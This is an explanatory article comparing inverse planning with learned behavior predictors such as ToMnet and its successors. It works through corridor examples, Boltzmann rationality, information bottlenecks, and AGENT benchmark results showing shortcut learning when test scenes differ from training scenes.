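# Latent goal variables in learned behavior predictors, compared with inverse planning

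## Predicting an agent in a new environment

Behavior prediction is the task of forecasting what an agent will do from a record of what it has done. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a character in a game. Automated cars need to predict the behavior of pedestrians, and household robots need to predict the behavior of the people they help. Psychologists study the same ability in humans as part of theory of mind, the capacity to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires to others and to use them to explain behavior.

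Predicting an agent's behavior is harder when its environment changes. A commuter who has walked down the same street for a year will take another on the day it closes, though the record of that year's walks contains no such detour. An observer who knows where the commuter works can still predict the detour. This requires a goal that stays fixed when the streets change and a procedure for computing what the goal requires in the new layout. Inverse planning has both because a modeler writes the procedure by hand. Neural networks trained on behavior start without such a procedure. Some of them do contain a variable that functions as the goal, and researchers have tested in several ways how well it supports predictions in new situations.

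### One record, three predictors

An environment E consists of the states an agent can be in, the actions available in each state, and the dynamics, which determine what state follows each action. In a maze, the state is the agent's position and the actions are steps. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Rewards express what the agent is trying to achieve. For example, the agent may receive a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal g. A planner takes a goal and an environment and returns the actions that serve the goal in that environment.

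An observer watches the agent in E and keeps a record D of its states and actions. Then the agent turns up in a different environment, E', and the observer has to say how probable each action a is in state s. There are three ways to compute the answer:

- Inverse planning: P(a|s,E',D) = Σ_g P(g|D) π_plan(a|s,g,E')
- A direct behavior model: q(a|s,E',D)
- A learned model with a goal variable z: Σ_z q(z|D) p(a|s,z,E')

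Inverse planning runs a hand-specified planner, π_plan, for each candidate goal and sums the outputs, weighted by each goal's probability. A direct behavior model is a single trained network that maps the record and scene to an action. A learned goal-variable model has the same two-factor structure as inverse planning, but learns both factors. The first, q(z|D), infers the variable z from the record D, and the second, the behavior generator p, predicts behavior from z and the scene.

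### Inverse planning in a corridor

To find P(g|D), the observer asks under which goal the planner would have produced the observed behavior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the probability that the planner gives to every recorded action:

P(g|D) ∝ P(g) Π_t π_plan(a_t|s_t,g,E)

The planner scores the goals in the old environment and turns them into predictions in the new one. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe proposed the name "inverse planning" in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, by analogy with the saying that vision is inverse graphics.

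Baker and colleagues allowed for suboptimal actions, because if the model assumed that the agent always took the best action, one suboptimal step would permanently rule out the true goal. Their agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value, π(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is the value of action a in state s. The rationality parameter β "controls how consistently higher-reward responses are selected" (*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, 2026). At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches a perfect optimizer.

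Suppose the observer first sees the agent in a corridor, with a red object three steps to its left and a blue one three steps to its right. The agent wants one of them and the observer has no idea which, so P(red) starts at 0.5. Each step costs 1, and the value of a step is minus the length of the whole trip if the agent takes that step and then goes the shortest way. For an agent that wants red, stepping left makes a trip of three steps and stepping right a trip of five. With β = 1 it steps left with probability e^−3/(e^−3 + e^−5), which is 0.88, and right with probability 0.12. (The planner of Baker and colleagues also counts in the missteps the agent will make later; leaving them out keeps the arithmetic short.)

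The agent takes two steps left. An agent seeking red would do this with probability 0.88 × 0.88, and an agent seeking blue with probability 0.12 × 0.12. The ratio is e^4, or about 55 to 1, which raises P(red) to 0.98. Someone then swaps the objects, so that red is on the right, and returns the agent to the middle. The inverse planner predicts a step right with probability 0.982 × 0.881 + 0.018 × 0.119 = 0.87, although every observed step went left.

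The choice of β affects both the inferred probability of each goal and the predicted action given a goal. At β = 0.5, a step toward the goal has probability 0.73, so the same two steps raise P(red) only to 0.88, and the predicted probability of a step right drops to 0.68.

In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) derives the exponential form from a requirement, going back to Luce (1959), that how strongly an agent prefers one action to another must not depend on what other actions are available. In Pitis's version, the ratio of the two actions' probabilities is a function ψ of only the difference in their values. With three actions, the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c must equal the ratio of a to c. So ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), where d₁ is the difference in value between a and b, and d₂ is the difference between b and c. The only increasing functions that satisfy this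 are exponentials. With only two actions, as in the corridor, the requirement also allows other functions. Pitis proposes this as a rule for how an agent should choose, so the derivation is not evidence that people choose this way.

The requirement fails for similar or correlated actions. If the corridor agent has two buttons that both move it left, the predicted chance that it moves away from an object on its right rises from 0.12 to 0.21, though the agent itself hasn't changed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) also notes that Boltzmann rationality describes a failure to optimize and is not in itself a model of learning or exploration. The observer in the corridor would therefore mistake an agent that went left just to see what was there for one that wants red.

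Infants seem to make the same kind of predictions as the inverse planner. In experiments by Gergely, Csibra and colleagues, infants repeatedly watched a circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object. Once the obstacle was moved out of the way, the infants looked longer, a sign of surprise, when the circle kept to its old curved path than when it went straight. Infants who had seen the same jump with nothing to jump over looked equally long at both paths. Baker and colleagues ran an inverse planner on a version of these scenes and got the same pattern. When the first scene had an obstacle, the model predicted that the straight path was much more likely in the second. When it didn't, only a more complicated goal, such as reaching the object by way of a certain point, could explain the detour, and the model gave the two paths similar probabilities.

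The list of candidate goals matters as well as the planner. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) extended the approach in three experiments with adults, which *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, 2012) reports at length. In one, 23 participants saw example paths through a simple maze and rated which of two paths the agent would take from a new starting point. A model that allowed for a subgoal on the way correlated with their ratings at 0.96, compared with −0.03 for a model that allowed only a single destination. Both models assumed the same kind of planning, but the single-destination model always predicted the direct route because its list didn't include the goal that participants attributed to the agent.

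### What the modeler writes by hand

Inverse planning carries over to the new corridor because the modeler has already specified how corridors work. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) write that the approach is attractive because knowing the utilities a rational agent assigns to outcomes lets one predict its decisions in a new environment, but they caution that people are not rational in this sense.

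The parameter β is supposed to account for the difference, but it has to be set. The best-fitting value was 2 in one of Baker's experiments, 0.5 in another and 5 in the third, although the mazes were similar. Part of this variation matters little, since a wide range of values above 2 fit nearly as well in the third experiment. Still, the variation is awkward for a parameter meant to describe how rational agents are.

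The planner also has to model what the agent knows. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed people a student who walks past a Korean food truck, looks behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there and returns to the Korean one. People concluded that he was hoping for a Mexican truck, which was nowhere in the scene. A planner that assumes the agent knows the whole map cannot represent that hope, so the researchers had to write one that included the agent's beliefs and line of sight.

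Richer planners need more computation. Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, collected routes from people in six small mazes, hiding from some of them which exit was which or how the paths ran. An inverse planner that considered all possible mental states together quickly needed too much computation to run exactly, and it was not necessarily accurate either. Switching between simpler planners, each with its own assumption about what the person knew, predicted the routes better with less computation. Pöppel and Kopp also criticize earlier studies for mostly designing such models for one scenario, comparing them with human ratings of artificial paths, and not checking how they perform with the same parameters once the situation changes.

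An inverse planner is hard to outperform when its assumptions match how agents behave. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians who walk nearly the shortest way to one of 24 places, as a Boltzmann-rational inverse planner assumes. They treat that planner's accuracy as an approximate ceiling. In the hardest test, the pedestrians were new and held unfamiliar false beliefs about which places were closed. After three quarters of the route, the inverse planner picked the right destination 58% of the time. Their own network, which infers explicit beliefs and desires and predicts the destination from them, was right 52% of the time, compared with 38% for a network with the same inputs but no training on beliefs and desires. The planner's accuracy is a ceiling only because the simulated pedestrians behave as the planner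 assumes, and the researchers say that such assumptions rarely hold outside controlled settings.

### Learning the prediction directly

The simplest direct behavior model is behavior cloning, which trains a network to imitate recorded actions. There is good reason to prefer direct models when data are plentiful. Ho and Griffiths review work on how people choose between gambles. Psychological theories beat off-the-shelf machine learning when there were 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, but an unconstrained neural network beat every existing psychological theory when there were more than 10,000. However, the test gambles were of the same kind as the training gambles, and Ho and Griffiths warn that a system trained in one domain can have trouble in a related one.

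Suppose the objects in the corridor stay in the same places in every training episode. Agents that went left before go left again, so "this agent goes left" predicts their behavior as well as "this agent wants red" does. When the objects swap places, a network that has learned the first description still predicts a step left with great confidence, and is wrong. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes the worry that deep networks solve theory-of-mind tasks by "shortcuts" of this sort.

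This failure depends on the training data as much as on the network. If the same network were trained on thousands of corridors with the objects shuffled between episodes, "goes to red" would still predict the agent's behavior but "goes left" would not, so a direct model could get the swap right. But nothing in the model forces it to learn the right description when the data fit both. Benchmarks such as *AGENT* (2021) test learned predictors and inverse planning on the same scenes to see how much this matters.

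*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between the two approaches. Direct imitation needs a lot of data and is brittle, while inverse planning works with few observations but requires heavy computation and has to be set up by hand for each domain.

### A variable in place of the goal

Learned goal-variable models are designed to infer a goal and then predict actions from it, as inverse planning does, but they learn both steps from data instead of relying on hand-built ones. ToMnet, which computes an embedding of each agent's character from its past episodes, is the best-known early example. Splitting the prediction into q(z|D) and p(a|s,z,E') does not guarantee that z represents a goal. Training favors any summary of the record that improves predictions, and in corridors where the objects never move, "goes left" predicts actions as well as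 "wants red". A model with a latent variable can therefore fail when the objects are swapped, in the same way as a model without one.

Suppose training did shuffle the objects, z has come to represent the object the agent wants, and the model now passes the swap. Red is on the right, but a wall now blocks the corridor two cells to the right of the agent. The only way around is a second corridor above, with one opening directly over the agent and another over red. The shortest route to red takes five steps and starts upward, while stepping right first leads into a dead end and lengthens the trip to seven. A planner with the same β = 1 computes these route lengths from the map and, with P(red) still at 0.98, gives the upward step a probability of 0.77. A behavior generator trained only on open corridors infers the correct goal but wrongly predicts "right", because in all of its training examples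 an agent that wanted an object on the right stepped right.

Transferring a learned goal variable to a new environment depends on two conditions. The variable must keep its meaning, so that a value that stood for "wants red" in the old environment still does in the new one. The behavior generator must also produce the right behavior for combinations of goal and environment that were absent from its training. Inverse planning meets both conditions by construction, as long as the modeler's assumptions hold, because the goal is "be at the red object" wherever that object is, and the planner recomputes the route for each map.

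Baker and colleagues recognized the need for the second condition before the deep learning era. They raised it as an objection to a method by Rao, Shon and Meltzoff in which the observer learns an agent's policy for each of its goals. Such an observer can infer goals and predict actions in a static environment, but it has no basis for predicting actions when the environment changes and the policy has to change with it.

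A wrong prediction alone is not enough to identify which condition failed, but setting the goal variable by hand can help. If the prediction is still wrong when the generator is given the true goal, the generator is at fault. Doering and colleagues did something similar by replacing their network's desire variable with a handmade one that represented a single category of destination, such as food. The predicted probability of destinations in that category rose by 0.34 on average. It rose by only about 0.15 when they instead used the average of the desires the network had inferred from trips in that category. Their generator therefore responds to its goal variable, but they tested this on the map it was trained on, so the result is weak evidence about new maps.

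A predictor may also carry something other than a goal into a new environment. Jha and colleagues gave a predictor 20 time steps of a scripted agent's behavior in one grid world and had it predict the agent's next 10 actions in another. Their method has a language model write short programs that would explain the behavior, weighs the programs by Bayes' rule, and runs the most likely ones in the new world. It predicted better there than behavior cloning and a form of inverse planning, although less well than in the original world. Some of the scripts had a goal, such as finding all the green blocks, but others were routines like "patrol counterclockwise", which a search over destinations describes poorly. The setup suits the method because programs produced the agent's behavior. Still, inverse planning assumes an agent with a goal, and some behavior is easier to predict as a habit.

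### Kinds of novelty

"New situation" can mean quite different things, and a model may handle one and fail another. Five kinds cover most of the tests in the literature:

- A new agent, whose record was not in the training data. This mainly tries q(z|D), the step from record to variable. The held-out pedestrians of Doering and colleagues are a case, and so are their unfamiliar false beliefs, since the map itself stays the same.
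- A new goal, meaning one that no training agent pursued. In inverse planning the modeler can add it to the list of candidates. In a learned model there may be no value of z that stands for it.
- A new layout, with familiar things in other places. The swapped corridor tests whether the variable has kept its meaning.
- A new kind of obstacle, such as a wall where training had only open floor. Here the generator can fail even with the goal in hand.
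- New dynamics, where the same action has a different effect: a floor turns slippery, or a button that used to move the agent one cell now moves it two.

The kinds of new environment can overlap, and tests often combine them. New dynamics are the one case where a hand-specified planner is no safer than a learned generator, unless someone updates the planner. If the left and right buttons trade places in the swapped corridor, and the agent knows this but the modeler does not, the inverse planner assigns its 0.87 probability to the wrong button.

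## ToMnet: a learned embedding of each agent's character

ToMnet is a neural network that takes recordings of an agent in several mazes and predicts what the agent will do in another. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) designed it to learn from behavior alone, with no hand-specified planner. ToMnet uses a character embedding in place of the goal used in inverse planning. This embedding is a vector that summarizes how the agent's past episodes differ from those of other agents.

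### Three networks trained as one

The mazes are grids of 11 by 11 squares with randomly placed walls and four colored objects. On each turn an agent moves one square or stays put, and the episode ends when it "consumes" an object by walking onto it. ToMnet receives the whole grid and all of the agent's moves, but not the agent's identity, rewards or policy. Three networks turn this record into a prediction:

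- The character net computes a vector from each past episode separately and adds the vectors up: e_char = Σ_j f(τ_j), where τ_j is the record of episode j and f is a learned network.
- The mental state net computes a second embedding from the current episode so far and the character embedding. It covers what changes within an episode, such as which parts of the maze the agent has already seen.
- The prediction net takes both embeddings and the present state of the maze. It is ToMnet's behavior generator.

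The prediction net has three outputs. One is the probability of each next action, and another is the probability that the agent will consume each object before the episode ends. The last is the successor representation, a map of where the agent will spend its time. For each square s it estimates

SR_γ(s) = (1/Z) Σ_k γ^k · 1[the agent is on s after k more steps]

where Z makes the values sum to 1. With the discount γ at 0.5 the map mostly covers the next few steps, and at 0.99 it covers the rest of the episode almost evenly. The training loss adds up the errors of the three outputs with equal weight. All three describe behavior, so nothing in the loss asks for a goal.

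In each training example, the network sees some past episodes of one agent and predicts that agent's behavior in another maze. Rabinowitz and colleagues call this meta-learning, because training improves the network's ability to learn about a new agent from a few episodes. The weights come to encode what the agents in the population have in common, like a prior, and the embedding encodes what the past episodes reveal about one agent, like a posterior. After training, the weights stay fixed, and computing a new agent's embedding takes only one pass through the character net, whereas an inverse planner has to run its planner for every candidate goal.

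ToMnet needs a lot of training data. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, repeat a criticism by Julian Jara-Ettinger, who studies theory of mind in humans, that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old, and that an infant who learned this way would need 175,000 labeled demonstrations a day. The word "labeled" is a little unfair, since the labels are just what the agent did next, which infants also see, but this is still an enormous amount of data for mazes this small.

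### Random agents

The simplest experiment used agents without goals. Each agent chose among five actions with the same probabilities in every situation. These probabilities came from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities, and agents drawn with the same concentration parameter α formed a species. At α = 0.01 an agent nearly always repeats one action, while at α = 3 most agents mix several.

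Bayes' rule gives an exact prediction for these agents. If an agent has taken action a in n of N observed steps, the probability that it takes a next is (n + α)/(N + 5α). After a single step left, the probability of another is 1.01/1.05 = 0.96 in the near-deterministic species (α = 0.01), but only 4/16 = 0.25 in the more random one (α = 3). When trained on 1,000 agents of one species, ToMnet came close to the values for that species without being given the formula.

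ToMnet also predicted worse on a species it had not trained on. The formula implies this, because an observer with the wrong α would assign a probability of 0.96 to a step whose correct probability is 0.25. Training on both species together largely fixed the problem, because the network learned to infer an agent's species from its observed actions. The quality of ToMnet's inference therefore depends largely on how well the training population matches the observed agent. An inverse planner likewise infers poorly when its prior over goals is bad.

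With a two-dimensional embedding, the agents spread out according to how often they had taken each action. The embedding encoded these action counts, which are all there is to learn about a random agent from its behavior.

### Agents that want an object

Each of the next agents received a reward for consuming an object, with almost all of the reward on its preferred color, and lost 0.01 for every step. The agents planned with value iteration, an algorithm that computes the best action in every state, so they always took an optimal route. Walls and objects changed places in every maze, so summarizing an agent as "goes left" predicted very little, and training favored a summary that referred to the objects.

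After seeing one full episode in one maze, ToMnet made predictions for another maze that resembled the agent's actual behavior. A harder test showed it only a single state and action from each of up to ten past mazes. Predictions improved with each extra snapshot. They were better than chance even with no snapshots, because all agents of this kind share some behavior, such as moving out of corners. When walls shut an agent in with only the blue object, ToMnet predicted that it would take the blue one, although its past behavior suggested that it preferred pink. Taking blue is optimal there because consuming any object ends the episode and avoids the penalty for further steps. The prediction net had therefore learned some of what a planner computes for mazes of this type.

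When the embeddings had two dimensions, those of 100 agents separated by preferred object, and agents with no recorded behavior lay in the middle. The same happened when the network was trained only to predict the next action. A reader can tell from the plot which object an agent prefers, though ToMnet never inferred a reward function.

In another version, a fifth of the agents received a penalty of 0.5 per step and so generally went to the nearest object. One episode could be enough for ToMnet to recognize the type. If an agent had walked a long way to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go to the orange object from anywhere in the next maze. If it had taken a green object close by, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would go to the nearest object. This caution is reasonable because an agent that prefers green and an agent with a high step penalty would both have taken that green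 object. An inverse planner that included step penalties among its hypotheses would make similarly cautious predictions.

### Trained agents and the information bottleneck

Agents that plan optimally are easy to model by hand, so the case for learning a model is stronger for agents whose behavior nobody has written down. Rabinowitz and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three species of neural network agents to visit a subgoal and then consume a preferred object. Blind agents received only their own last action and reward. Sighted agents without memory reacted to a 5-by-5 window of squares, while sighted agents with memory could also use what they had seen before.

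ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents and was tested on 120 others. Each set came from its own 30 separately trained networks, ten per species. The researchers made four agents from each network by permuting the color channels in its input, so that a network trained to seek blue would seek pink. The agents in each set were therefore somewhat less varied than 120 separately trained networks would be.

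The losses on held-out agents show what each part contributes (lower is better):

| Parts in use | Next action | Object consumed | Successor representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction net only | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| With mental state net | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| With character net | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| With both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
| With both, character embeddings shuffled between agents | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |

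The prediction of which object an agent will consume depends mostly on the agent's character embedding. Giving the prediction net another agent's embedding is much worse than giving it none, so the net relies on this input. Its next-action predictions are then slightly worse than assigning equal probability to all five actions, which gives a loss of 1.61. The full network did about as well on new agents as on the training agents, where its action loss was 0.72.

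This embedding had eight dimensions, and the researchers could find no structure in it. Cutting it to two, as before, made training go badly. What worked was an information bottleneck, a penalty on how much the embedding tells the prediction net about the agent. The character net now outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each dimension, and the prediction net receives a random draw from that normal distribution. The loss gains a term β·D_KL(q‖p), which measures how far the agent's distribution q is from a fixed standard normal p. For one dimension the divergence is

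D_KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every agent incurs no penalty, but it is pure noise. To carry information about an agent, it has to shift its mean or narrow its spread, and either change adds to the penalty. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the divergence is 3.8. At the final β of 0.01, this adds 0.038 to the loss, so using the dimension is worthwhile only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than 0.038. The researchers raised β gradually from zero, which let the network learn to predict before the penalty made it compress the embedding. They applied the same penalty to the mental state embedding.

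After this, the embedding was interpretable. Four of its eight dimensions had collapsed to noise, two encoded the agent's species, and two encoded its preferred object.

The embedding also split the sighted agents without memory into two clusters that the researchers had not known about. Feeding the average embedding of each cluster into the prediction net showed that one group explored the maze clockwise and the other counterclockwise. The agents were following walls, some by the left-hand rule and some by the right-hand rule.

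### New agents in mazes of a familiar kind

These experiments tested ToMnet on new agents in new mazes, and in the main experiments both came from the training distribution. Every maze had the same four objects, the same dynamics and a random number of walls, with at most six in the mazes for trained agents. The blocked corridor that makes a generator trained on open floor fail would not be unusual for ToMnet, because its training data included agents walking around many walls. The results show that a network can learn what a goal implies across a varied family of mazes. The experiments did not test whether this extends to kinds of obstacles outside that family, and a later version of ToMnet did poorly on such cases in the AGENT benchmark.

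In the mazes for trained agents, the four objects sometimes traded places when the agent reached its subgoal. An agent that could not see the swap carried on toward the old location of its preferred object. ToMnet receives the whole grid as input, but it still largely predicted this mistake, though it somewhat overestimated how much distant swaps would affect the agent. It made the same predictions even when its training data contained no swaps.

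Rabinowitz and colleagues take this as a sign that an implicit grasp of false beliefs can arise just from observing competent agents with limited sight. But the network may only have learned to ignore objects outside an agent's view. In ordinary episodes, those objects don't affect the agent's next step, so training favors ignoring them, and doing so also gives the right prediction after an unseen swap. The network does generalize to an event absent from training, but this is an easy case because the agent moves as it would have without the swap, whereas a new kind of obstacle would force it to take a different route.

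In a further experiment, the researchers did supply labels for mental states. They trained the agents to report where they believed each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict these reports. This worked, but the researchers doubt that the method would scale, because real agents rarely report their beliefs and there are far too many possible beliefs to predict.

### A goal variable or a summary of behavior

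In the mazes, the character embedding does much of what a goal variable should do. It separates agents by their preferences, carries over from one maze to the next, and affects which object the model predicts. But it also encodes traits that are not goals, such as how far an agent can see and which way it goes around a wall. Blind agents had preferred objects too, but the preference dimensions stayed at the uninformative default for them because their preferences didn't affect their behavior and so couldn't help predict it.

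The embedding is therefore better described as a summary of the differences between agents that help predict behavior in the training environments. When agents differ mainly in what they want, the summary looks like a goal, and when they act at random, it is a tally of their actions. Whether the embedding represents a goal doesn't matter for predicting behavior in familiar mazes, but it does in unfamiliar ones. Knowing that an agent wants blue still helps predict what it will do in a new maze, while knowing that it moves the way blue-seekers move in the training mazes may not.

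An embedding of another agent can be informative even when there is no goal behind it, so recognizing an agent and predicting its results are weak evidence that the embedding contains a goal. In *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) computed embeddings of poker players from records of their play. For Leduc Poker, a simplified form of the game, a linear classifier using these embeddings picked the right player out of 500 in 58% of cases, compared with 0.2% by chance. The embeddings also helped predict how much a player would win, even though the players in that test were neural networks with random weights, which were not trying to win. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise reports that a linear classifier can identify an opponent from embeddings, including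 one trained to predict the learner's own future rewards.

One remedy is to train on labels of the agents' beliefs and desires. Doering and colleagues, who simulated pedestrians walking to places they believe are open, argue that without such labels nobody can distinguish a model that infers mental states from one that has learned a behavioral correlate. They also built a network that learned the labels as a side task but made its predictions from raw embeddings. In their hardest test, it reached 41%, compared with 38% for the network without labels and 52% for the one that had to predict through explicit beliefs and desires. Most of the gain therefore came from forcing the prediction through the labeled variables rather than from the labels alone.

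However, the labels limit what the network can represent. Its desire variable is a list of probabilities for 24 known places, so it can't represent a preference for a place on another map. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) has a similar restriction, because its network predicts intentions from a predefined list for each environment, such as picking up an onion in the cooking game Overcooked. A label gives a variable a definite meaning, but often only in the environment it was written for. ToMnet's embedding has no predefined list, but its training data restrict it in much the same way, because the agents in the mazes never wanted anything beyond the same four objects.

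In *HiVAE*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built a network with three layers called belief, desire and intention and trained it without labels for any of them. They concede that the layers "lack explicit grounding to actual mental states". They also compared ToMnet with inverse planning on a map of a real campus with 3,185 locations, using the Brier score, a measure of error in probability forecasts. After a quarter of a walk, ToMnet had the lower error, at 0.86 against 0.96. Near the end, the inverse planner had a much lower error, at 0.42 against 0.72. The planner computes distances on the map directly, and these become more informative about the destination as the path unfolds. The map and pedestrians were both familiar, conditions in which a learned model ought to perform best.

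### What the successors changed

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* that adding up episodes into one vector can easily lose a rare but informative event from long ago. Their network, ToMMY, keeps a character embedding but also stores every moment of the past episodes in a memory. It compares moments of the current episode with the stored ones and retrieves a weighted average of the stored moments, giving more weight to similar ones.

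ToMMY was tested on an agent that picks up a ball of its favorite color in one room and then walks through others containing balls it ignores. ToMMY predicted the preferred color better than ToMnet did, and its retrieval weights were high for the past moment when the agent picked up its ball. The advantage held when the current episode had five rooms, although training episodes had only three. This goes a little beyond the training distribution, but it tests only whether the network can infer the agent's preferred color from its past behavior. It doesn't show whether the network could predict a route through a longer building.

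*ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) uses character embeddings for teamwork in an Overcooked kitchen, where each delivered soup earns 20 points. Its network must also predict whether each of a teammate's reward weights is positive, negative or zero, so part of its training concerns what the teammate wants. The embeddings then go into a diffusion model, a generative network that produces joint plans for both players by removing noise step by step.

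The embedding helped when ToMCAT had past episodes to compute it from. Given four episodes with a teammate of the same type, ToMCAT and its teammate averaged 23.5 points, compared with 14.2 for a planner given only its own role and 42 for pairs of agents trained together. Without past episodes, ToMCAT had to compute the embedding from the game in progress and scored 12.5, no better than the planner without embeddings. Even the "unknown" teammates in this last test came from the set of policies that had produced the training data, and all the tests used the same kitchen.

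According to *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), most methods that learn a partner's preferences do so for a single task, and the results transfer poorly to other tasks.

*ToM2Vec* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) changes what the embedding has to match. It trains a language model to produce ten vectors that resemble its partner's internal activations while the partner reasons about its next move. During training the partner is a copy of the same model, so its reasoning is available as a target. Afterwards the model produces the vectors using only its own view of the game. In Overcooked this raised the average score from 94.7 to 106.7, while training the model to describe the partner's reasoning in words raised it only to 97.6.

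The benefit carried over to partners from other model families. With GPT-5.4 as the partner, the gain over the untrained model was 17.3 points. This is a bigger transfer than ToMnet's to its held-out networks, which came from the same training recipe as the rest. But the model recomputes its vectors from the current situation at each decision, so they are more like the output of ToMnet's mental state net than like a character embedding. They describe what the partner is probably thinking now, and no part of them is meant to stay fixed when the partner moves to a different kitchen.

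## AGENT and BIB: learned predictors against inverse planning

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ToMnet in mazes of the kind it had trained on. Two benchmarks from 2021, AGENT and BIB, are harder because their designers deliberately made the test scenes differ from the training scenes. Both follow a method from research on infants. An observer watches an agent behave consistently and then sees it in a changed scene, where researchers measure how much the agent's behavior surprises the observer. An observer that has inferred the agent's goal should be surprised by a change of goal but not by a change of route.

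### Expected and surprising videos

The benchmark *AGENT* consists of short 3D animations in which a ball, cone or cube heads for objects past walls, ramps, platforms and gaps in the floor. Each trial begins with one or more familiarization videos of an agent's typical behavior. A test video then either fits that behavior (expected) or doesn't (surprising). The trials belong to four scenarios:

- Goal preferences: the agent goes to one of two objects. At test it should go to the same object, even if the two have swapped places.
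- Action efficiency: the agent makes a detour to get past an obstacle. When the obstacle changes, it should take whatever route is now most efficient.
- Unobserved constraints: a screen hides the middle of the agent's curved path. When the screen falls, there should be an obstacle behind it that explains the curve.
- Cost-reward trade-offs: the agent crosses a medium obstacle to reach one object but only an easy obstacle to reach another. When both objects are present, it should choose the first.

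The swapped corridor would belong to the first scenario, and the blocked one is close to the second.

A predictor gives every test video a surprise rating. Its accuracy is the share of video pairs in which it rates the surprising video higher than the expected one, so guessing scores 0.5. The dataset has 1,920 training trials, 480 validation trials and 960 test trials. The training trials contain only expected videos, so they give a learned predictor no examples of surprising behavior.

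Three hundred people rated how surprising the videos were in a quarter of the test trials. When their ratings were averaged, every surprising video scored higher than its expected counterpart. An individual rater ordered about 91% of the pairs correctly.

### BIPaCK and ToMnet-G

The inverse planner in this comparison is BIPaCK, short for Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge. It rebuilds each scene in a physics engine, with boxes for obstacles and balls for the agent and the objects. Each of its hypotheses assigns a reward r_g to every object g and a set of weights w to the effort of moving. A path planner then looks for the trajectory that maximizes

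r_g − Σ_t w·f_t

where g is the object the agent ends up at and f_t describes the force needed for step t.

BIPaCK gives each hypothesis a likelihood proportional to e^(−0.2D), where D is the distance between the hypothesis's planned path and the observed path. If one hypothesis misses the observed path by 5 units and another by 15, the first has e², or about 7.4, times the likelihood of the second. BIPaCK uses these likelihoods to reweight the hypotheses on the familiarization videos. It then rates the surprise of a test video as the average distance between the agent's path and the paths that the hypotheses predict. It uses the training data only to calibrate the costs, rewards and physical quantities such as friction.

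ToMnet-G, an extension of ToMnet, represents a scene as a graph whose nodes are the agent, the objects and the obstacles. A network computes a character embedding from the familiarization videos, combines it with the first state of the test scene and predicts the agent's trajectory. The surprise rating is the difference between this trajectory and the real one. ToMnet-G has no physics engine and no planner. In the main results, both models received the exact positions and sizes of everything in the scene, so the differences in their results don't come from vision.

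The researchers ran five tests, and the table gives the results of three. In one, they trained on all trial types. In another, they trained a separate model for each scenario, leaving out one trial type and testing on it. In the third, they trained on three scenarios and tested on the fourth. In the two tests not in the table, they trained on a single trial type in one and a single scenario in the other.

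| Scenario | ToMnet-G, all types seen | One type held out | One scenario held out | BIPaCK, all types seen | One type held out | One scenario held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal preferences | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Action efficiency | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Unobserved constraints | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Cost-reward trade-offs | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
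| Overall | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

ToMnet-G is about as accurate as a single person when its training data includes every type of trial. When the test trials are of a type it wasn't trained on, it loses most of its advantage over guessing, while BIPaCK's accuracy hardly changes.

### The right answer for the wrong reason

The 0.90 score overstates what ToMnet-G had learned about goals. In goal-preference trials of types 1.2 and 1.4, the test video puts a harder obstacle in front of the less preferred object, while in types 1.1 and 1.3 both objects are equally hard to reach. ToMnet-G got every pair right in types 1.2 and 1.4, but only 57% in type 1.1 and 67% in type 1.3. According to *AGENT*, the network had learned that the agent always moves away from the object behind the harder obstacle. It could use that cue without representing which object the agent preferred. In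 type 1.1, where only the preference matters, it did little better than guessing, even though its training data included trials of that type.

This is called shortcut learning, where a network relies on a cue that gives the right answer in the training data but for the wrong reason. The cue here is partly sound, because a planner does avoid obstacles that take more effort to cross. But a planner also accounts for what the agent wants, and the network did not.

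The same shortcut probably explains some of the scores on held-out scenarios. In the cost-reward scenario, type 4.2 has a harder obstacle in front of the less preferred object and type 4.1 doesn't. After training on the other three scenarios, ToMnet-G scored 0.95 on type 4.2 and 0.55 on type 4.1. It seems to have transferred only the shortcut, because it had learned little about preferences.

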